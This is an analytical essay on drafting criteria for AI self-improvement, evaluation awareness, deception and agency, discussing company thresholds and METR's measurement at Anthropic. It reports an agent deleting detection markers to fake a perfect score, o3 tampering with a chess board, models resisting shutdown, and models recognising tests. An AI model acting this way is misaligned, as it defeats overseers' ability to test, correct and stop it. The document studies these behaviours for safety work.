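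After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. For example, agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to generate several solutions and pick the best.

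Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, and performance improved less. This is the most relevant result for a criterion about recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents, at least over 80 steps on one kind of task. One agent also cheated. When told to reduce false claims about having used its tools, it removed the markers the researchers used to detect such claims and got a perfect score.

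*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that changes the model's weights. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes about it, and trains on those notes. A second training process rewards notes that lead to better answers. When the model answered questions without seeing the passage, it got 33.5% right after training on the passage alone and 47% after training on the notes. On a small set of easy visual puzzles, a similar method raised success from 20% to 72.5%. However, as the model learned new passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

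The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code and SEAL changes its own weights, so a criterion that required one kind of change would miss the other system. "Modifies itself" covers both, but it also covers the echo filter and the agent's notes. Neither research system was dangerous, since each improved at a narrow set of tasks and depended on a model trained by someone else.

### A model that designs its successor

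The criterion also misses the case that worries people most. Suppose a company asks its best model to design the next one. The model writes the training code, chooses the data, runs hundreds of experiments and fixes whatever breaks. The company then trains a new network from scratch. The old model's weights and scaffold are unchanged, so it has not modified itself. If the new model designs its own successor in the same way, the process becomes a loop in which no system modifies itself.

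Adding "or its successor" to the definition lets in new trivial satisfiers, because developers often use an old model to label or filter the training data for a new one. For example, a spam filter can label or filter the emails used to train its replacement.

Companies have mostly dealt with this by writing criteria about the pace of AI research, regardless of which system is being improved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its self-improvement category as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, "including to increase the system's own capability". Under this definition, self-modification is one way to accelerate research. But a US Senate bill, S. 2938, still refers to a system modifying its own functions.

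A criterion based on the pace of AI research also has trivial satisfiers, because faster chips and more researchers both speed up the work. The drafter therefore has to specify how large the speed-up must be, what to compare it with, and how much of it must come from AI.

### Anthropic's two routes

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to add its first threshold for AI research and to stop treating replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025, it split the AI research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration.

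The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has one threshold, which a model can meet in two ways. The first is met if the model could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

That is a demanding test. A model that could replace all but three of several hundred researchers would fail it, and so would one that could replace everybody at six times the cost. The work that models must take over to pass also changes over time. If Anthropic gives more research to AI, its remaining human researchers will be those doing work that the models can't yet do, such as deciding which results to trust. Models could therefore fall short of "full substitution" for a long time, even as people do a shrinking share of the work.

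The second route is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

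### Why doubling the rate turns 9 into 81

Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Its example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these changes have the same effect as using 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold "effective scaleup".

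A second year at the same rate multiplies the total by 9 again, so the gain over two years is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling the rate therefore gives an 81-fold gain in one year, where many readers would expect 18-fold. In general, progress at *r* times the baseline rate gives a one-year gain of 9 to the power *r*.

| Rate compared with baseline | Gain in one year |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 27-fold |
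| 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 2 (Anthropic's threshold) | 81-fold |
| 5 | 59,049-fold |

Doubling researchers' productivity is a much smaller change. Suppose AI tools let every researcher do twice as much, and algorithms then improve at twice the usual rate. The yearly gain from algorithms rises from 3-fold to 9-fold. The supply of chips still grows 3-fold, because it depends on factories and money, so the total yearly gain is 27-fold, or 1.5 times the baseline rate. To reach 81-fold with the same chips, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their usual rate.

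Even that 27-fold figure is probably optimistic, because doubling the work rarely doubles the progress. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, and faster coding doesn't give them good ideas any sooner. One commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if people spend half their time on things other than coding, and faster coding can't replace any of that work, then even instant coding can at most double their output of code. Another commenter says that their team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR don't all agree with his assumptions, so the size of this effect is still in dispute.

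The threshold in version 3.0 originally referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic specified the rate of progress in version 3.1 and described the change as a clarification. But for anyone who had taken the threshold to mean researcher productivity, the change made it much harder to reach.

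Version 3.4 settled another ambiguity. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, perhaps because chips became scarce, but research by AI systems kept it steady. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without AI. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because progress may continue at the same rate if the slowdown and the help from AI keep offsetting each other. That makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway loop, but it also means AI could take over most of a company's research without triggering the second route, as long as overall progress didn't speed up. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

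### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold measures productivity, the reading that Anthropic rejected. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges it "not too high", because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. OpenAI requires stronger security for a model that reaches High.

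The Critical level covers recursive self-improvement, and a model can again reach it in two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is to be "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, a lagging indicator, is to cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, and a fifth of the time would be about four weeks. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

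In May 2026 a forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that this threshold triggers too late. The post estimates that if progress jumped to five times its old rate and stayed there for six months, roughly three years' worth of progress at the old rate would accumulate before OpenAI had to act. The correct figure is two and a half years, but the difference doesn't undermine the argument. The post also expects progress to keep accelerating beyond five times the old rate, in which case even more would accumulate. The leading indicator gives little warning, since it requires a model that already does research better than the best humans.

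The post's other main complaint is that nobody can measure the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement, give a way to tell when two steps between models are equivalent, or say how many months "several" is. It describes the leading indicator only as "a superhuman research-scientist agent." According to the post, even the best-studied trend, the efficiency of pretraining algorithms, has an uncertainty range of about a factor of three, so a fivefold acceleration might be hard to distinguish from noise.

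The complaint about undefined terms is the stronger one. A fivefold speed-up is easier to detect than a twofold one. METR's later measurement at Anthropic was precise enough to rule out a fivefold speed-up, but not to show whether the speed-up was above or below twofold. Requiring a larger change makes a threshold easier to apply, but also makes it trigger later. Crossing OpenAI's fivefold threshold also leads to a halt, while crossing Anthropic's twofold threshold doesn't automatically do so, so comparing only the numbers may make OpenAI look more permissive than it is.

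The post proposes a replacement based on METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that the horizon had passed two months, about the time a good researcher needs for a conference paper. This is far more specific, but it replaces a direct criterion with a proxy, and testers would need many tasks that take people two months. The post acknowledges that two months is somewhat arbitrary.

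So far OpenAI has applied only the High level to a released model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, states that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra meets the threshold, but doubts that the extra monitoring would be enough if it really mattered.

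### Asking the staff about Opus 4.6

Anthropic had to make a harder decision in February 2026, when AI R&D-4, the threshold for entry-level research work, still applied. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored so high on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the capability. According to the system card, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

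The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. According to a commenter on the forum post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, 11 people said no and five said that it probably or definitely could. Anthropic then questioned the five again, but not the 11. After this, the system card reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do it.

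The commenter rightly objects to this "asymmetric scrutiny". Some of the five may well have misunderstood the question, but so may some of the eleven, and following up with only one group can move the result in only one direction. The commenter also notes that the survey for the previous model covered only heavy users of AI, while this one included more general staff. The two surveys are therefore hard to compare.

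Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the safeguard no longer depended on 16 people's answers.

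Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research work, though another row of its table covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and might sabotage them.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticized the report's argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that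 the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check much of the report's case.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether the company's progress had doubled. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

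Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

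Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

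METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. Benchmarks may also overstate progress on messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run.

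The choice of baseline also matters, because the same measurements could put Anthropic above or below the threshold depending on which "expected" rate it uses. The threshold calls for a comparison with progress that had no significant help from AI, but Anthropic's researchers were already using AI tools in 2025. If those tools sped up progress in the baseline period, the true ratio would be higher than 1.9. But METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times its old rate, and the actual rate would be only about 1.6 times that.

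Outsiders can't settle this, because most of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. That may be true, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

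### What "or expect" changed

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

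In the footnote's example, a speed-up factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. No available measurement can detect a difference that small, so a company that relied only on observed progress could have kept saying "not yet" for months.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models. Without the words "or expect", it could have kept its August position, since even METR's central estimate was slightly under 2.

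The wording also addresses the main complaint about OpenAI's lagging indicator, which is that much of the extra progress has already happened by the time anyone has measured a doubling over several models. If safeguards take months to build, a company should start building them when it sees the acceleration coming.

The policy's use of "expect" sets no deadline or probability. A researcher who believed in 2020 that AI would automate research by 2035 already expected progress to double eventually. A startup with one small model and an ambitious business plan could expect the same. The policy's second condition, that AI must plausibly be responsible for the doubling, doesn't exclude either of them, because both expect AI to cause it. Changing the wording to "expects, with a probability of at least 50%, within the next six months" would exclude the 2020 researcher and give an outside reviewer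 a forecast to check later.

Anthropic also decides what it expects, and a company that wanted to avoid the duties could easily lower its forecast a little. Anthropic chose the more cautious answer this time, but it did so in a securities filing, where investors may be able to sue over a known risk that the company left out. The next company to interpret a similar phrase may not have that incentive.

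It is also unclear which models the decision covers. Under Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. A risk report that covers such a model must go to an external reviewer if the public version has significant redactions. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These duties apply when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a particular model, but the acceleration route measures a whole company's progress. Anthropic can therefore say it has met the threshold while no model it has built so far counts as highly capable.

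## Situational awareness and deception

People can count copies and measure the speed of research, but other criteria use words for mental states, such as "aware", "deceives" and "schemes". The Senate bill S. 2938 refers to "scheming behavior", and California's SB 53 to "deceptive techniques". The fairly specific fear behind these words is that a system could tell when people are testing it and behave well until they release it. But the words also apply to a lot of ordinary software.

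### Definitions of situational awareness

*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, sets out a common definition in which a model is situationally aware if it knows facts about itself, can make inferences about its situation, and acts on this knowledge.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines situational awareness more strictly. The model must know in technical detail how people develop models like it, and be able to recognize whether it is currently in training, testing or use. Its knowledge must also be "self-locating", meaning that it knows which facts are about itself. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary Brad Pitt who wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for any until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

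*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a matter of degree that testers can measure from behavior, and separates it from awareness in philosophy or psychology. Testers can therefore apply the definition without settling whether a model is conscious. However, they also can't use a simple program's lack of consciousness, the most obvious reason for denying that it is aware, to exclude it.

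Almost any program can report facts about itself and its circumstances, such as its version number and the name of the computer it runs on. A shop's chatbot may have a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer doesn't see) that begins "You are Ada, an assistant for a furniture store", and it repeats this when asked what it is. If the prompt said it was a lighthouse keeper, it would probably repeat that too.

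Requiring the system to act on its knowledge does little to exclude trivial cases. Web developers often run a test copy of a site next to the public one, and the software checks a setting to determine which copy it is. If it is the test copy, it doesn't charge credit cards or send emails. The software therefore recognizes its own stage of development and acts on that knowledge. The only part of Berglund and colleagues' definition it clearly fails is the requirement for detailed technical knowledge.

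A definition that requires real understanding would exclude some simple systems that do harm. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. The software had no understanding of regulators, but it defeated their tests for years before they exposed it in 2015.

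### Testing models for awareness

The first large test of situational awareness in language models was the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that models such as Claude 3 Opus scored far above random guessing and above always giving the most common answer, and were approaching the scores of human experts. Comparison with those baselines rules out luck, but not the possibility that a model has learned facts about itself by rote or is responding to familiar wording.

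Wording does seem to affect scores. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) neutrally paraphrased the dataset's questions about telling testing from real use. On the paraphrases, 13 of the 36 open models did significantly worse.

Google DeepMind, whose safety framework has levels for "instrumental reasoning", published tests in 2025 that required models to use such knowledge. Eleven tests covered situational awareness, and five covered stealth, the ability to get around oversight. None of the models reached a worrying level. The researchers designed the tests mainly to rule out danger. They reasoned that a model that fails them almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. A false pass, in which a model uses some shortcut, weakens that kind of argument less. But the result covers only the models of early 2025, which are now much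 less capable than the newest ones.

Most recent work concerns evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues did the first systematic study in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the study asked nine advanced models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

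Sources disagree on how well people did on the same task. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human score as about 0.92, while Nayan and colleagues give 0.819. The best model was well behind people by the first figure and level with them by the second.

Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They kept four of Needham and colleagues' versions of the question, added 16 more, including three indirect ones, and searched for the best set of up to five for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model beat its older ones. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own.

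They also found a flaw that affects earlier studies. Every model they asked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. About 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the conversation, when none of it should have. These tests therefore at least partly measure a reaction to writing style.

### Recognizing a test or recognizing its format

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to the word "know" in the title of Needham and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The models sorted transcripts, so they were judging somebody else's conversation. The critics point out that a network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

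The objection also applies to other studies. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is "analyzing prompts given to an AI assistant" and asks for a one-word label. With enough training examples, a text classifier like a spam filter could assign these labels without containing any information about itself.

Tests also tend to be recognizable by their format. They are often multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, while real users' messages are longer and less organized. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and found that the probe classified math questions from real users as tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

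To separate format from purpose, Devbunova had another model rewrite real requests in benchmark format, and she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in casual format. She trained two probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. She trained one using only the usual formatted tests and casual requests, and the other using all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of each kind that each probe labeled as tests.

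| Training | Formatted tests | Casual tests | Casual requests | Formatted requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected only format. The second probe looks much better, but Devbunova trained and tested it on prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize each prompt's source rather than its purpose.

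Nayan and colleagues gave 32 open models the same four kinds of prompt and looked at the models' own answers. The best score was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on Needham's chat transcripts, fell to 0.508, barely above guessing. Their largest models had about 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may well do better.

A model may have learned to recognize the format of a test, or to work out why someone is asking. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter, because a model that behaves well on anything resembling a test has defeated the test either way, much as Volkswagen's software defeated emissions tests. But the difference affects what testers should do next, since more natural-looking prompts will fix the test if the model reacts only to format, but not if it can work out why someone is asking.

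### Awareness that a model doesn't state

System cards usually report how often a model says in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. A criterion based on these statements would miss a model that recognizes tests without saying so.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that two measures of test awareness moved in opposite directions between Claude models tested by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths. The higher figures aren't a direct measure of awareness either, because the question itself may have suggested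 the idea of a test.

Reading a model's internal activity might avoid both problems. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open models tested, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention testing, with correlations below 0.19. But the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from chat logs, so the probes may also have detected differences in format.

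To check a detector of test awareness properly, researchers need to know which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a case by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection method, including ten probes, on the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared, but none reliably predicted it.

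The symbol is an imperfect label, though. The model added it to 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the researchers explicitly told the model it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94%, but the figure for one set of agent scenarios stayed at 0.4%. A missing symbol in those scenarios is therefore weak evidence of what the model had recognized. Even so, a criterion that relied on today's internal detectors would be hard to apply.

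### Bluffs and wrong answers

Simple systems can also satisfy definitions of "deception". For example, a poker program that bluffs would meet a criterion covering any system that "causes a person to believe something false in order to gain an advantage".

Bluffing in poker takes very little intelligence. A program could bet an amount equal to the pot, sometimes with a winning hand and sometimes with a worthless one. If a third of these bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins twice the pot a third of the time and loses an amount equal to the pot two-thirds of the time, so calling breaks even on average. The program can therefore bluff well using a random number and a fixed rate.

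Removing the words about advantage makes the definition even broader, because any wrong answer that somebody believes then counts as deceptive, including one from a calculator with a bug. The standard fix, given by Summerfield and colleagues, is to require that a system mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. This excludes honest mistakes, but not the poker program, which stores its real cards in memory while its bets suggest better ones.

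A definition could exclude the poker program by also requiring that the system mislead people against the wishes of those it works for, since the program pursues exactly the goal its owner gave it. Definitions of scheming usually contain something like this condition. Summerfield and colleagues quote one that refers to "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". But the condition would also exclude a model that lies to pensioners because a fraudster told it to, and a drafter worried about fraud would want to catch that model. The condition therefore belongs in a criterion about loss of control but not in one about misuse.

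### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming is repeating mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The excitement lasted until Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same result, recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange, and that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it.

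"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" criticizes scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having weak theory, and describing results in exaggerated language. Its example of an anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who retell the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing.

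Some reported examples of AI deception depend on a definition that was too loose. In one study, models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a bad move would count as a hack. In another study, a model in a fictional company wrote favorable comments about its employer's cars on request, and later didn't report this to an auditor who asked about unethical requests. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classed the request as unethical.

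Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely, and they answer several objections to their critique. One is that a single case is enough when the worst outcome is catastrophic. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and that only repeated observation can distinguish the two. Another objection is that models improve too fast for slow science. They concede that the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't hold on this point, and that releasing rough results early is sometimes right.

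The critics are least convincing on capability. One objection to their view is that a model able to scheme is a risk whether or not it tends to. They reply that the risk is of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. The strength of that reply depends on who gives the instructions. It also has little bearing on company thresholds, which mostly concern what a model can do. One well-documented success under instruction is real evidence that a model has a capability. The critique is much stronger against claims about what models do without being asked.

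### The shutdown dispute

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the full study, which covered 13 models. Each model solved math problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

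Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt also put shutdown first, even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models had misinterpreted their instructions. The researchers had told them to finish the problems but also to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the math as the main goal, and its reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. The team rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority and to explain how to comply. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. The models also complied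 when told that a newer model would replace them. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. Both sides now largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. The DeepMind team thinks it suggests an accident caused by unclear instructions, which clearer ones can prevent. Critics answer that being switched off gets in the way of almost any task, so this is the kind of reasoning they had worried about. They add that nobody can anticipate and forbid every harmful shortcut.

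Thorstad concludes that the results offer little support for the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, because the task was harmless, it was a single study, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. That seems right, but operators of real agents won't always have written an instruction about shutdown in advance, and without one, three models resisted nearly every time.

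A criterion about shutdown can mostly avoid the argument over motives, because an operator who can't stop a system has a problem whatever the system's motives are. But "Continues to run after a shutdown command" is too broad, since it covers any frozen program that doesn't respond to the close button. "Takes action to disable a shutdown mechanism after an authorized person has clearly stated that shutdown has priority" excludes the frozen program and most of Palisade's results. It would still include the 2% of cases in which Grok 4 disabled shutdown despite such a statement, unless the criterion also set a minimum rate.

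### What a control condition adds

A control condition repeats an experiment with one change, so that researchers can see what caused the result. DeepMind's team used one when it moved the shutdown request to after the math task. All three models complied every time, as expected if the conflict between instructions had caused the earlier failures to comply. Summerfield and colleagues suggest another control, in which the instructions conflict over something trivial. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and also told that a different one is better. If its behavior is as inconsistent as it is with shutdown, then the inconsistency isn't evidence of anything special about shutdown.

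Control conditions can also undermine the obvious explanation of a result. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it instead added that the situation was real. The models may have reacted to any hint that the answer had consequences, rather than specifically to being evaluated.

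*Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' own values biased their answers on a betting task. As a control, it tested the same task with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and the bias shrank greatly for most models. If the models had already taken the task for a test, the note should have changed little, so the original bias probably didn't come from unstated awareness.

A drafter can write the comparison into the criterion, for example by requiring that "on tasks that differ only in whether the system has evidence of being tested, it causes the specified harm substantially more often when the evidence suggests real use". The version-printing program, the chatbot and the transcript classifier don't meet this criterion, and neither does the website, because charging customers for what they buy isn't a harm. The Volkswagen software does, and so does a model that recognizes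 tests but never mentions it, since the criterion doesn't depend on what the model says. The comparison works only if testers can imitate real use convincingly. A model that recognized the imitation would behave well in both versions, so the two results would match.

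## Agency and autonomy

Self-copying, self-improvement and scheming are most worrying in a system that pursues goals on its own. Drafters often try to capture that quality directly, with words like "agent", "autonomous" and "goal-directed". The European Union's definition of an AI system includes "autonomy". Computer scientists were arguing about these words in the 1990s, and some of their best-known definitions cover a thermostat.

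### Thermostats and payroll programs

In their 1995 textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors". A thermostat does this with a thermometer and a switch. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) points out that every computer program does too, if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig meant the idea as a tool for analyzing systems, so this breadth wasn't a problem for them, but it would be a serious one in a law that placed duties on agents.

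Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that separated agents from ordinary programs. They collected ten existing definitions and tried several on a payroll program. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence or autonomy", which a payroll program might have if it started itself on a certain day each month. Under Franklin and Graesser's own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops.

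A thermostat still counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, since it heats the room and then measures the warmer room. They accept this and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They also think a spelling checker that corrects words as a person types might well be an agent.

Even the payroll program meets the definition if it runs every month and checks the company's bank balance before paying anyone, because last month's salaries then affect what it senses this month. A chatbot fails the "over time" condition if it answers one question about making a pathogen and then stops, although its answer could do far more harm than any payroll program.

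### Predicting behavior from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the "intentional stance," in which an observer predicts a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this approach, a thing is an agent if treating it as one is useful.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. A program that plays a game well is much easier to describe by its goal. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" predicts a lot of what it does.

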